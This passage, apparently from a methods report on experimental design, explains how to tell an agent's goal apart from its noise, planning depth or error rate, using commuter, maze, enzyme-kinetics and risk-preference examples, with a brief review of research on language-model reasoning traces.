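The case for a prior is strongest when the experimenter has measured competence separately. Suppose the commuter, asked to save money, took the route that was £1 cheaper on 73 of 100 trials. Updating the exponential prior on these results concentrates it around β = 1. If the updated prior applies to both goals, the limiting odds in the same-direction test at η = 1 rise from 1.5 to 1 to about 170 to 1 for saving money. If the experimenter applies it only to the money goal and keeps the original prior for the time goal, the odds rise only to about 7 to 1, so it is better to calibrate on both goals.

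The same data can badly mislead the experimenter if β changes between calibration and test. Suppose the commuter still wants to save money but now chooses more carefully, with β = 3. If the experimenter uses the updated prior for both goals, the limiting odds are about two trillion to one in favor of saving time, which is the wrong goal. A sharp prior has the same risk as a fixed β, so the experimenter should widen it to allow for how much competence varies between tasks.

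When no known reward is available, Ghosal and colleagues suggest estimating β from ordinary choices while averaging over the unknown reward. This would not help with same-direction trials alone. For the commuter with η = 3, the exponential prior would give a belief with 71% of its weight near β = 1 and 29% near β = 3, and more trials would only narrow the two peaks.

A wrong prior also affects which data the experimenter collects. Rainforth and colleagues describe adaptive experiments that keep choosing similar tests because the model is wrong and the method can't allow for that possibility. This would happen to an experimenter who is certain that β = 1, because the same-direction test would then have the higher expected gain at every stage and the opposed test would never be run. Someone who later reanalysed the data with a wider prior would get odds of 2.5 to 1.

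The experimenter can avoid much of this by using competence data for planning and a more cautious prior for the conclusion. Golchi and Hagar (2025), in *Bayesian Design of Experiments in the Presence of Nuisance Parameters*, distinguish a design prior, which describes the situations the experiment should be able to handle, from the prior used in the analysis. They average a test's power over the design prior to get what statisticians call its assurance. Suppose the experimenter runs 43 opposed trials and names the goal that most of the choices favour. If β is 1, this is right about 95% of the time. Averaged over the exponential prior, it is right only about 83% of the time, because some commuters choose almost at random. Raising that average to 95% would take more than 850 trials.

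In Golchi and Hagar's theory, nuisance parameters affect only how many observations a study needs, because it assumes that enough data would reveal all the parameters. The opposed test satisfies this assumption for any β above 0, but the same-direction test does not, so no sample size could give the same-direction test high assurance under the exponential prior.

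## An agent of unknown planning depth

The commuter's opposed test favours the right goal at any β above 0 because the commuter knows both fares and both journey times before choosing. In many other tests, the benefit of one option comes only after several steps. An agent that doesn't plan that far ahead may prefer the other option whatever its goal, and then even an opposed test can favour the wrong goal.

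### Looking k steps ahead

An agent with planning depth k values an option by the most reward it can collect in the next k steps if it starts with that option. It gives rewards within those k steps full weight and ignores later ones, as Skalse and Abate (2025) describe in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*. The agent chooses a move by applying the Boltzmann rule to these values, then plans again after each move, so it starts to count a distant reward once it is within k steps of it.

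Suppose an agent stands where two corridors of a maze meet, and entering one closes the other. The left corridor has a coin at its first step, and the right corridor has a prize at its fourth. A prize-seeker values the prize at 3 units and the coin at 1, while a coin-seeker values the coin at 3 and the prize at 1. At β = 1, a prize-seeker that looks four steps ahead compares 3 with 1 and goes for the prize 88% of the time. A prize-seeker that looks one step ahead compares 0 with 1 and takes the coin 73% of the time. A coin-seeker that looks one step ahead takes the coin just as often if its β is 1/3.

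Noise alone could not cause this confusion, because it never makes a far-sighted prize-seeker choose coins more than 50% of the time. Repeating the test doesn't resolve the confusion, because for any rate above 50%, some coin-seeker chooses coins at that same rate. This includes the 95% that the one-step prize-seeker reaches at β = 3.

Moving the prize to the first step of its corridor solves the problem. The one-step prize-seeker can then see both rewards and takes the prize 88% of the time, which no coin-seeker with a β of 0 or more would do. But an experimenter can't always do this, because large rewards often take several steps to earn, and the rewards that fit within one step may be small.

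### A near test and a far test

Suppose the large prize has to stay where it is, and the experimenter has only a small coin and a small prize to place beside the agent. This gives two tests.

| Test | Steps to the coin | Steps to the prize | Prize goal favours | Coin goal favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 1 | 1 | Prize by 0.5 | Coin by 0.5 |
| Far | 1 | 4 | Prize by 2 | Coin by 2 |

The figures in the last two columns apply to an agent that can see both rewards. Suppose its true goal is the prize and its true β is 1. The rival hypothesis is a coin-seeker with any planning depth and any non-negative β. Its β may differ between the tests, since planning a route can be harder than choosing between two things at hand. When the rival is fitted as well as possible, the tests give the following evidence per trial.

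| True agent | Near test (nats) | Far test (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Prize-seeker that looks four steps ahead | 0.030 | 0.328 |
| Prize-seeker that looks one step ahead | 0.030 | 0 |

The near test has the same value differences as the commuter's opposed test, so it gives the same 0.030 nats for either agent. On the far test, the far-sighted agent takes the prize 88% of the time and a coin-seeker does so at most 50% of the time, which gives 0.328 nats. A coin-seeker can match the one-step agent exactly on the far test, so the test gives 0 nats for that agent.

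If a single β governed both tests, far trials would be useful even with the one-step agent. For that agent, the far test is equivalent to the commuter's same-direction test, with the coin ahead by 1 unit under one goal and by 3 under the other. A mixture of 85% near and 15% far trials would then give 0.039 nats, as it did for the commuter. But the calculations below allow a separate β for each test.

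### Four designs for an unknown depth

Let w be the share of far trials. A design then scores 0.328w + 0.030(1 − w) if the agent looks four steps ahead and 0.030(1 − w) if it looks one step ahead.

An experimenter who assumes the agent is far-sighted sets w to 1, because a far trial is worth almost eleven near trials. If the assumption is wrong, the score is 0.

The Bayesian average usually leads to the same design. If p is the probability that the agent is far-sighted, a far trial is worth 0.328p on average and a near trial 0.030, so every trial goes to the far test once p exceeds about 9%. An experimenter who is 90% sure that the agent is short-sighted would still run only the far test, which reveals nothing about a short-sighted agent's goal. Averaging efficiencies instead of raw scores raises the threshold to about 52%. Either way, the averaged design uses only one of the two tests, except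 at the threshold, where all mixtures score equally.

Maximising the lowest raw score has the opposite result. The one-step agent always gives the lower score, and far trials reduce that score further, so every trial goes to the near test. If the agent is far-sighted, this design is only 9% efficient.

The standardised maximin design makes the two efficiencies equal. If a fraction w of the trials are far, the efficiency is 1 − w for the one-step agent and w + 0.092(1 − w) for the far-sighted agent. Both are about 52% when about 48% of the trials are far.

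| How the experimenter chooses | Far trials | Trials for 5 nats, four-step agent | Trials for 5 nats, one-step agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume a four-step agent | 100% | 15 | No number is enough |
| Maximise the average score, if p is above 9% | 100% | 15 | No number is enough |
| Maximise the lowest raw score | 0% | 165 | 165 |
| Maximise the lowest efficiency | 48% | 29 | 315 |

The maximin design needs the most trials if the agent is short-sighted. An experimenter who can switch tests partway through can do better by starting with about 15 far trials. If the agent mostly takes the prize, the experiment can stop there, because no coin-seeker would do that at any planning depth. If it mostly takes the coin, the experimenter switches to the near test. This takes around 15 trials in total for a far-sighted agent and 180 for a short-sighted one.

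### What each experimenter concludes about a short-sighted agent

Suppose the agent wants the prize but looks only one step ahead. An experimenter who assumes four steps and a β of 1 runs only far trials, on which the agent takes the coin 73% of the time. Each trial adds an average of 0.92 nats in favour of the coin goal, so after ten trials the odds typically reach about 10,000 to 1 for the wrong goal. Estimating β doesn't correct the error, because an analysis that assumes a far-sighted agent can predict at most 50% coins under the prize goal. The evidence still favours the coin goal by 0.11 nats per trial.

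The Bayesian experimenter runs the same trials but allows for short-sightedness when interpreting them. Their conclusion then depends on the prior, as it did in the commuter's same-direction test. Suppose the experimenter gives far-sightedness a probability of 90% and β an exponential prior with mean 1, whatever the goal or depth. After many trials, the odds in favor of the coin goal settle at about 8 to 1. If the prior probability of far-sightedness is 50% instead, they settle at about 1.5 to 1.

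The experimenter who maximised the lowest raw score runs only near trials, sees the agent take the small prize 62% of the time and correctly concludes that it wants prizes. These trials contain no information about the agent's planning depth, so the experimenter cannot tell whether it would go after a distant prize.

With the standardised maximin design, the agent takes the prize on 62% of near trials and the coin on 73% of far trials. The near result rules out a coin-seeker and the far result rules out a far-sighted prize-seeker, so the experimenter learns both the goal and the limit on foresight. This works only if the analysis allows for a short-sighted agent. An analyst who still assumed that the agent planned four steps ahead with a β of 1 would find an average of 0.38 nats of evidence per trial for the coin goal, because the misread far trials would outweigh the near ones.

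### A worst case that includes random choice

The raw worst case gave a usable design here because the true β was 1. If the range of true values includes β = 0, every design has a lowest score of 0, because prize-seekers and coin-seekers make the same choices at that value. Every design is then optimal under this criterion.

Excluding β = 0 helps little. If β can be as low as 0.1, a one-step agent gives at most 0.0003 nats per trial, so guaranteeing 5 nats would take about 16,000 trials.

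Efficiencies avoid this problem for every positive β. At β = 0 the efficiency is 0 divided by 0, so the experimenter has to leave that value out. As β approaches 0, a far trial with a four-step agent becomes worth about 16 near trials, up from 11 at β = 1. But the standardised maximin design over all positive values of β still puts about 48% of the trials on the far test and guarantees an efficiency of about 52%.

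### Inferring depth from behaviour

An experimenter who can vary the distance to the prize can measure planning depth directly. A prize-seeker with a depth of two takes the prize when it is one or two steps away and the coin when the prize is three steps away. The switch is also evidence that the agent seeks the prize, since a coin-seeker doesn't favour the prize at any distance. If the preference for the prize weakens gradually with distance, the agent may plan far enough ahead to reach the prize but give later rewards less weight.

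*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) illustrates the same reasoning with a maze containing a blue star and an orange star. The agent heads for the orange star when both are easy to find, but for the blue star when the route to the orange one is harder to work out but not longer. No reward function could make both choices optimal, but a limited search explains them. Jacob et al. suggest that someone who knew the agent's limit could help it with a hint about its first move. A hint could also help test what the agent wants, because it makes up for poor foresight without changing the agent's goals. This test would not work with an agent that follows any instruction it gets.

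Jacob and colleagues infer an agent's reward together with its search budget, the number of steps it searches before acting. They simulated five agents with budgets of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 in mazes with five exits, and tried to recover the budgets and the value of each exit from the agents' routes. Their model recovered the budgets almost perfectly and predicted 44% of the agents' moves in new situations. A Boltzmann model that assumed full knowledge of the maze predicted 20%. Its fitted temperature did not differ significantly between the agents with budgets of 1 and 20, so a fitted temperature can't be used to tell that an agent is short-sighted.

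The researchers fitted the same kind of model that had generated the agents' behaviour, which is the easiest possible case. Even then, the goal was harder to recover than the planning depth. Jacob and colleagues attribute the remaining prediction errors entirely to wrong values for the exits, though some must come from the agents' random choices.

### Planning depth in games

Researchers usually infer people's planning depth from games, where the goal is known because everyone wants to win. In chess, Jacob and colleagues found that the inferred search budget rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed. Their model correctly predicted 44.2% of moves, compared with 43.8% for the best existing method, so prediction accuracy alone gives little reason to believe the inferred budgets.

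Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) give stronger evidence in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* because they also changed the conditions of play. They used four-in-a-row, a game similar to noughts and crosses on a 4-by-9 board. Their model scores positions by patterns such as three in a row, searches the most promising continuations and sometimes misses a pattern. Planning depth is the length of the best line of play that the search finds. Over five sessions, the planning depth of 30 players rose by about a quarter of a move per session. It also rose with practice among 1,000 users of a phone app.

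In a separate experiment, players had 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. With more time they planned further ahead, as expected if the measure of depth is valid. But they also overlooked more patterns and did not play any better, so an experimenter who looked only at results would have missed the change in depth.

The pattern weights are the closest thing to a goal in this model, since they determine which positions a player prefers. Van Opheusden and colleagues checked that a change in these weights does not show up as a change in depth when they fit the model. The check covers only the patterns in the model, and they acknowledge that they can't rule out others. The model fits individual players best at a depth of four to six moves. That is more than the players reported, but the later moves in such a plan are only loosely worked out.

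Planning depth also depends on the task. Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, gave people gem-collecting puzzles and compared their first attempts with planners of depths one to eight. In each group of puzzles, the planner that most often fitted best had the minimum depth those puzzles required. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, found that people who are new to a game simulate it quickly and without looking far ahead. The paper's comparison model of an expert searches about five moves deep.

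An experimenter can't measure an agent's planning depth on short, easy problems and assume it will plan as deeply in the far test. Even the best planner needs only one step in the near test. Calibration problems should require as much foresight as the far test and be equally familiar to the agent.

### When goal and depth are both unknown

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) studies experts who share an unknown reward but have different, unknown discount factors. In a small example with two experts, the researchers tried every pair of discount factors on a fine grid. For every pair, some reward reproduced both experts' behaviour exactly, and about 40% of these rewards did badly on new tasks. With three experts, only the true discount factors fitted the experts' behaviour, in this example and two others.

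A third expert helps because each expert adds more equations than unknowns. An experimenter with only one agent might get a similar benefit by testing it under several time limits, if the limits change its foresight but not its goal. Yao and colleagues assume complete knowledge of each expert's choice probabilities, which a real experiment could only approximate.

Observing one agent at one planning depth is not always enough to identify its reward. Skalse and Abate prove that for any reward, another reward produces the same behaviour at the agent's own depth but different behaviour at another depth. If one depth is a single step and the other is longer, this holds in nearly every environment that ends after a limited number of steps.

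A building with several rooms illustrates the reason. A one-step planner's choices show how much better each option is than the others in the same room. They don't show which room is worth reaching, because the agent never compares rooms, but a planner with more foresight needs that information. The theorem concerns an observer who considers every possible reward. An experimenter who is considering only the prize goal and the coin goal, rather than 1,000 candidates like the robot in Ghosal and colleagues' simulations, can still tell the two apart with the near test.

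Planning depth can also vary from moment to moment. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) fit a single reward and a depth that depends on the situation. They used data from 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 overtaking on a simulated highway. Their model predicted 65% of actions in the crossing task and 72% on the highway, compared with 55% and 63% for a standard method that assumes unlimited foresight. Plain imitation, which infers neither a reward nor a depth, reached 69% and 79%, so better prediction doesn't show that the inferred depths are right.

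The rewards inferred by the two methods agreed almost as closely as those from repeated runs of the same method. In these tasks, the assumption about foresight affected the predicted actions more than the inferred goal. But nobody knows the participants' true rewards, and both methods could be wrong in the same way. In the highway task, a measure of how planning depth changed near other cars varied a lot between training runs. Kim and colleagues propose testing the inferred depth by putting participants under time pressure, as van Opheusden and colleagues did.

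### Language models that write out plans they don't use

Some language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which seems to show their planning depth directly. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had 27 model configurations play four-in-a-row against one another, and analysed the 14 whose full reasoning they could read. Another language model turned each piece of reasoning into a tree of moves and replies. The deepest line in a tree averaged 1 to 3.5 moves, depending on the model, counting both players' moves.

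The models did not act on the deeper parts of these trees. Chen and colleagues compared a rule that carries values back from the end of each line with one that uses only the position after the first move. The one-move rule predicted the chosen moves better for every model they fitted. When they let the weight of deeper positions vary, the best-fitting weight was close to zero.

They then removed parts of the written reasoning from three models and had each model choose again. Deleting everything about the chosen move changed the decision in 32% to 60% of cases. Restoring only the paragraphs about the move and its immediate consequences reduced the share of changed decisions to between 2.5% and 4.5%. Restoring the deeper analysis as well lowered it by at most another 2.1 percentage points.

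An experimenter who inferred planning depth from the written plans would therefore assume too much foresight and might use every trial for the far test. The results come from one game and leave out proprietary models such as GPT-5, which show only summaries of their reasoning. Chen and colleagues also point out that ignoring distant positions may be sensible for a model that predicts them badly. Such an agent could have the distant prize as its goal and include it in its plan, but still take the coin because it gives its own forecast little weight.

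## Designs that both discriminate and estimate

In the maze, near trials alone showed that the agent wanted prizes, but not how far ahead it planned. An experimenter who needs to know both can look for a design that shows both. Statisticians often have the same two aims. For example, a chemist who has found the right curve usually wants to estimate its parameters too, but the best trials for choosing between curves may be poor for estimating parameters.

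### An enzyme experiment with two aims

Atkinson and Bogacka (2011), in *Optimum Designs for the Equality of Parameters in Enzyme Inhibition Kinetic Models*, measured how far the two aims conflict when a drug slows down an enzyme. Their model extends the Michaelis–Menten curve:

speed = VS / (K(1 + I/C) + S(1 + I/U)).

S is the concentration of the substance that the enzyme works on, and I is the concentration of the drug. The constant C determines how strongly the drug slows the reaction when S is low, and U does the same when S is high. If C and U are equal, a model with one fewer parameter is enough. The aims are to find out whether C and U are equal and to estimate V, K, C and U.

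Statisticians often judge a design for the second aim, estimation, by *D-optimality*. An *information matrix* M, with one row and one column for each parameter, summarises how precisely the design would estimate the parameters. A D-optimal design maximises the determinant of M, written |M|, which minimises the range of parameter combinations that remain plausible after the experiment. With a single parameter, M is a number, and doubling it halves the variance of the estimate. A design's *D-efficiency* is the ratio of its determinant to the largest attainable one, raised to the power 1/p, where p is the number of parameters. D-efficiency translates into extra trials in the same way as T-efficiency.

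Atkinson and Bogacka's best design for estimation puts a quarter of the trials at each of four combinations of concentrations. Their best design for discrimination uses similar combinations but puts half the trials at the one with little substance and some drug. When C and U are nearly equal, the efficiencies are as follows.

| Design | T-efficiency | D-efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Best for estimation | 72% | 100% |
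| Best for discrimination | 100% | 78% |
| Grid of 121 combinations | 1.1% | 5.3% |

An experimenter who uses the discrimination design therefore needs about 28% more trials to estimate the parameters as well as the best design would. One who uses the estimation design needs about 39% more to discriminate as well as the best design would. The conflict is mild and stays mild when C and U differ more. At the largest difference Atkinson and Bogacka tried, the two figures were 69% and 77%.

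The grid, which they describe as typical of the field, does far worse at both tasks. Its T-efficiency is at most 3.4%, so it needs at least 29 times as many trials as the best design. It covers drug concentrations from 0 to 100 in steps of 10, while all the optimal designs use only concentrations below about 4.1.

The discrimination design estimates this well partly because the two models differ by only one parameter. Atkinson and Bogacka note that when the models differ by more, a T-optimal design typically has too few distinct settings to estimate the larger model. Tommasi (2024), in *Optimal design of experiments for model discrimination*, gives an example with a four-parameter dose-response curve, where the goal is to determine whether the measurement error is constant or grows with the response. The best design for this puts 23% of the trials at the lowest dose and 77% at the highest,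 but two doses are too few to estimate the curve's four parameters.

### The DT-criterion

Atkinson introduced a compound criterion for both aims in 2008. May and Tommasi (2011), in *Model selection and parameter estimation in non-linear nested models*, give a general formula for several models. With two models, and with precision wanted only for the p parameters of the true one, it becomes

Φ(ξ) = (1 − κ) ln T(ξ) + (κ/p) ln |M(ξ)|.

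The weight κ lies between 0 and 1. A design that maximises Φ is T-optimal at κ = 0, D-optimal at κ = 1, and *DT-optimal* for values in between. Dividing by p stops the estimation term from growing just because a model has more parameters.

Because Φ uses logarithms, only proportional changes in T and |M| matter, so their different units don't affect the choice of design. Maximising Φ is the same as maximising a weighted geometric mean of the T-efficiency and the D-efficiency. For any κ strictly between 0 and 1, a design that fails completely at either task scores minus infinity and so can never be selected.

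For choice data, T becomes the KL form of the T-criterion. Tommasi proposed this version, the DKL-criterion, in *Optimal designs for both model discrimination and parameter estimation*. The criterion can also include the precision of the rival's parameters and the discrimination score when the rival is true, which gives four terms, each with its own weight.

### The commuter's compound design

Applying the criterion to the commuter requires a measure of how much each test reveals about β. Woods and Lewis, in *Continuous Optimal Designs For Generalised Linear Models Under Model Uncertainty*, use the standard information matrix for responses with two possible outcomes. With β as the only unknown, one trial contributes

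(difference in value)² × P(A) × (1 − P(A)).

If the commuter is saving money with β = 1, a shared or same-direction trial contributes 0.197 and an opposed trial only 0.059. The fare difference in the opposed trial is half as large, so a change in β affects the choice less.

The table shows the best designs for several values of κ, with the rival's β free as before. D-efficiency here measures how well the design estimates the money-saver's β.

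| κ | Opposed | Same-direction | Shared | T-efficiency | D-efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66% | 0% | 34% | 100% | 54% |
| 0.25 | 61% | 0% | 39% | 99% | 57% |
| 0.5 | 42.8% | 5.5% | 51.7% | 85% | 70% |
| 0.75 | 0% | 28% | 72% | 49% | 100% |

At κ = 0.5, an experimenter with 200 trials would run about 86 opposed, 11 same-direction and 103 shared trials. Compared with the T-optimal mixture, this design has a 15% lower T-criterion but provides about 30% more information about β.

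The same-direction trials limit the β at which the rival, goal 2, best fits the data. This β rises with the share of shared trials. When it reaches 0.51, goal 2 fits the same-direction test as badly as the shared test, and the two tests are equally informative about the money-saver's β. Adding only shared trials would raise the rival's β further, but a few same-direction trials hold it at 0.51, because goal 2 fits those best at β = 1/3. The benefit is small. An even split between opposed and shared trials, with no same-direction trials, has a T-efficiency of 91% and a D-efficiency of 65%, and the geometric mean of the two is within half a percent of the best.

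The test-by-test check for KL-optimal designs extends to compound designs through an *equivalence theorem*, which May and Tommasi prove for the general criterion. For the commuter, it requires one calculation for each test:

(1 − κ) × (test's divergence / design's average divergence) + κ × (test's information / design's average information).

The divergence is the KL divergence from the best-fitting rival. The design is optimal exactly when this number is at most 1 for every test. At κ = 0.5, the opposed test gets 0.79 + 0.21 and the other two tests get 0.29 + 0.71 each, so all three equal 1. For the T-optimal mixture, the shared test gets 1.43, so an experimenter who also wants to estimate β should run more shared trials. The theorem requires the rival to have a single best fit, as it does here.

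### Choosing the weight

κ says how much estimation matters, and no calculation can settle that. One convention is to choose the weight at which both efficiencies are equal. In an example from lecture notes by LTCC, a London teaching programme in mathematics, both are then about 96%, so the experimenter loses almost nothing. For the commuter the two efficiencies meet at about 77%, with κ = 0.55.

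A high κ is risky because the opposed test gets no trials once κ passes about 0.71. At κ = 0.75, the other two tests together still have a T-efficiency of 49%, but only if the same β applies to both. If β can differ between tests but can't be negative, the design gives 0 nats of evidence, while the T-optimal mixture keeps the evidence from its opposed trials.

When κ = 1, even combining the two tests may provide no evidence, because every mixture of same-direction and shared trials, including shared trials alone, is equally good for estimating β.

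### What the extra precision is worth

The T-optimal mixture estimates β reasonably well without any compound criterion, because its shared trials measure how carefully the commuter chooses. After 100 trials, the standard error of β is about 0.31 with the T-optimal mixture and 0.27 with the compound design. If the estimate is 1, then using values within one standard error of it, the experimenter would predict that the commuter takes a route that is £1 cheaper on 67% to 79% of trials with the T-optimal mixture and 67% to 78% with the compound design.

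The compound design takes 113 trials to reach 5 nats, instead of 96. An experimenter could also run the 96 trials first and then add 17 shared ones, but this gives a standard error of 0.27, compared with 0.25 for the compound design. So a compound design is a small improvement for an agent with one unknown β. It matters much more in cases like Tommasi's dose-response curve, where the best discrimination design can't estimate the parameters at all.

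If the experimenter only wants to know the goal, extra precision about β has no value of its own. It may be worth running more trials to get it if the experimenter will reuse the estimate, since a good estimate could save many trials in later experiments with the same commuter. As with any calibration, though, the estimate may no longer be accurate if β changes in between.

The other good reason is that the verdict may have to include competence. When one route is £1 cheaper, a commuter who wants to save money takes it on 55% of trials if β = 0.2 and on 95% if β = 3. The goal is the same in both cases, but anyone who has to predict the commuter's behaviour also needs to know β.

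### If the assumed β or goal is wrong

The compound design is still a local design because it assumes that β is 1. Its advantage for estimation depends more on this assumption than its power to discriminate does. A careful commuter almost always takes a route that is £1 cheaper, so observing another such choice adds little information about how careful the commuter is. When β is above about 3.3, an opposed trial, with only 50p at stake, provides more information about β than a shared trial.

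If β is really 4, the 66/34 mixture still has a T-efficiency above 99%, even though the experimenter chose it for β = 1. The compound design gives up some evidence about the goal in order to estimate β better, but here its T-efficiency is 86% and it provides about 8.5% less information about β than the T-optimal mixture.

The compound design also estimates β under an assumed goal, so an analyst who assumes the wrong goal will report the wrong β. With the design for κ = 0.5, a commuter who is saving money with β = 1 looks most like a time-saver with β = 0.51. An analyst who concluded that the goal was to save time would therefore also think the commuter about half as careful as they are. A more precise estimate would make the wrong β look more certain.

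If the commuter is saving time, the best tests for estimating β are different too. The options in the same-direction test then differ by three units, and with β = 1 one trial contributes 0.407 to the information about β, twice as much as a shared trial. Tommasi's four-term criterion is calculated by assuming each model is true in turn. For the commuter, weighting all four terms equally, with β = 1 under whichever goal is true, gives a very different mixture.

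| Design (opposed / same-direction / shared) | T-efficiency, saving money | T-efficiency, saving time | D-efficiency, saving money | D-efficiency, saving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-optimal (66 / 0 / 34) | 100% | 37% | 54% | 26% |
| Compound, κ = 0.5 (42.8 / 5.5 / 51.7) | 85% | 40% | 70% | 37% |
| Four equal terms (40 / 43 / 17) | 57% | 81% | 72% | 57% |

An experimenter with no idea which goal is true has good reason to prefer the last design. It cuts the efficiency for detecting a money-saver to 57% but doubles the efficiency for detecting a time-saver, and it estimates β better in both cases.

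### Robust versions

Vajjah and Duffull, in *Generalisation of T-optimality for discriminating between competing models*, tested what happens when a compound design assumes the wrong model. Their example is how the body clears an overdose of paracetamol. The rate of clearance may stay proportional to the concentration, or it may level off as in a Michaelis–Menten curve, and which model is right affects how doctors should use the antidote. The two models make similar predictions at normal doses but differ after an overdose.

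Vajjah and Duffull built three compound designs. One assumed that clearance was proportional, another assumed that it levelled off, and a third, robust design allowed for either. They simulated 100 data sets for each design under each true model, and counted how often a likelihood ratio test picked the right model.

| Compound design | Correct if clearance is proportional | Correct if clearance levels off |
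|---|---|---|
| Assumes proportional clearance | 70% | 13% |
| Assumes clearance levels off | 40% | 87% |
| Allows for either | 52% | 87% |

Assuming proportional clearance led to very poor results when the assumption was false. The evidence that the robust design beats the second one is weaker, because it comes from the difference between 52% and 40%, and with 100 data sets each figure has a standard error of about 5 points.

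A single design can sometimes discriminate efficiently between two models whichever one is true. In *Optimum experimental designs for choosing between competitive and non competitive models*, Atkinson (2012) found such a design for two models of enzyme inhibition.

Including discrimination in the criterion may also add little. *Optimal Designs For Parameter Estimation And Model Discrimination*, by Waterhouse, Eccleston and Duffull, compares designs for an experiment with two candidate models, a straight line and an EMAX curve. A design chosen only to estimate both models well already had a T-efficiency of 86%. Adding the T-criterion raised this to 89% and lowered the D-efficiency for the EMAX curve from 100% to 98%. No design was best for all three purposes, but as with the commuter's T-optimal mixture, a design made for one purpose was already fairly good for the other.

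Other robust versions deal with unknown parameter values. Tommasi averages the discrimination efficiency over a prior on each model's parameters, taking each model as true with a stated probability. Woods and Lewis average over a set of aims as well as models and parameter values. An experimenter could use their method to give weight to commuters with β = 4 for both discrimination and estimation, which would prevent the loss described above.

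In *Optimal designs for discriminating between dose-response models in toxicology studies*, Dette, Pepelyshev and colleagues (2010) take a worst-case approach to a family of five dose-response curves, in which the simpler curves are special cases of the more complex ones. They choose designs that maximise the lowest efficiency over all the models in the family. They report that these designs choose well between the curves, estimate the chosen curve's parameters quite efficiently, and seem robust to wrong nominal values.

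### From discrimination to estimation

An experimenter who can work in stages doesn't need to fix κ in advance. While the goal is in doubt, precise estimates of β under either goal may turn out to be useless, but once one goal is well supported, its β is worth measuring. Wiens proposes sequential designs that start by discriminating between models and move towards estimation or prediction as one model gains support.

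May and Tommasi give an explicit rule for changing the weights. After each batch of trials, the experimenter re-estimates the parameters and uses a series of likelihood ratio tests to select a model. The weight on estimating a model's parameters is the square of the proportion of batches in which that model has been selected, and with two models the rest goes to discrimination. If the experimenter has selected each model half the time, discrimination gets a weight of 0.5. If one model has been selected eight times out of ten, estimating that model gets 0.64, estimating the other gets 0.04, and discrimination gets 0.32. A model selected every time gets a weight just below 1, so discrimination always keeps some weight.

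They prove that the probability of selecting the true model tends to 1, and that the designs approach the D-optimal design for that model. Because the experimenter keeps updating the parameter estimates, a wrong nominal value matters less and less. The proof applies to nested models, where each simpler model is a special case of the next, but the commuter's two goals are not nested.

If an experimenter used the same weights for the commuter anyway, the D-optimal design at the end would be a problem, because the best design would contain no opposed trials by the time the tests had selected saving money in five batches out of six. The remaining shared and same-direction trials could still show that the verdict was wrong, but only if the commuter chose equally carefully in both tests. An experimenter who isn't sure of that can keep a minimum share of opposed trials until the end.

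## Risk preference or noisy choice in human experiments

Several economists have reported that people with lower cognitive ability are more averse to risk, meaning they give up more average winnings for a safer prize. Dohmen and colleagues found this in a representative sample of Germans, Burks and colleagues among trainee truck drivers, and Benjamin and colleagues among Chilean high-school graduates. Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2016), in *Risk Aversion Relates to Cognitive Ability*, asked whether the layout of the tests had produced the result. People with lower ability also make more mistakes, and many of these tests are laid out so that mistakes look like caution.

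People with lower cognitive ability are less likely to own shares, and the reason matters for policy. If they dislike risk, staying out of the stock market may suit them, but if they are making mistakes, clearer financial products could help.

### A price list, row by row

The usual test is a *multiple price list*, a series of choices between a safer and a riskier lottery in which the riskier one improves from row to row. Andersson and colleagues used two lists. In every row of the first, the safe lottery pays 30 or 50 Danish crowns with equal probability, averaging 40. In the second, it pays 25 or 45, averaging 35. The table shows the risky lottery's payoffs, with the second list as printed in their later paper.

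| Row | List 1, risky lottery | Average | List 2, risky lottery | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 or 60 | 32.5 | 2 or 40 | 21 |
| 2 | 5 or 70 | 37.5 | 2 or 50 | 26 |
| 3 | 5 or 80 | 42.5 | 2 or 55 | 28.5 |
| 4 | 5 or 90 | 47.5 | 2 or 60 | 31 |
| 5 | 5 or 100 | 52.5 | 2 or 65 | 33.5 |
| 6 | 5 or 110 | 57.5 | 2 or 70 | 36 |
| 7 | 5 or 120 | 62.5 | 2 or 75 | 38.5 |
| 8 | 5 or 140 | 72.5 | 2 or 95 | 48.5 |
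| 9 | 5 or 170 | 87.5 | 2 or 135 | 68.5 |
| 10 | 5 or 220 | 112.5 | 2 or 215 | 108.5 |

In the first two rows of list 1, the safe lottery has the higher average payoff. From row 3 onwards, the risky lottery does, so a risk-neutral person, who cares only about averages, makes two safe choices and then switches. Someone who dislikes risk needs a bigger prize to take the risky lottery, so they switch later. The number of safe choices therefore serves as a measure of risk aversion. On list 2, a risk-neutral person switches at row 6, after five safe choices.

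Economists often describe risk preferences with the utility function x^(1−γ)/(1−γ), where x is the amount won and γ is the coefficient of relative risk aversion. A risk-neutral person has γ = 0, and a higher γ means more risk aversion. Each value of γ is a goal hypothesis, and the person's tendency to make mistakes is the nuisance parameter. Someone with γ = 0.5 who makes no mistakes chooses the safe lottery five times on list 1 and eight times on list 2.

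### How random errors change the count

Suppose that on each row a person picks at random with probability e and otherwise chooses the lottery they prefer. If they prefer the safe lottery on s of the ten rows, the expected number of safe choices is

s(1 − e/2) + (10 − s)e/2 = s + e(5 − s).

Errors pull the count towards five. They raise it for people who would switch in the upper half of the list and lower it for people who would switch in the lower half. The table compares people who make no errors with people who pick at random on 40% of rows.

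| True γ | List 1, no errors | List 1, e = 0.4 | List 2, no errors | List 2, e = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3.2 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 3.8 | 7 | 6.2 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 6.8 |

On list 1, mistakes make a person with γ = 0.25 look more risk averse than they are, and on list 2 they make the person look less risk averse. If people with lower ability make more mistakes but have the same preferences as everyone else, ability will correlate negatively with measured risk aversion on list 1 and positively on list 2.

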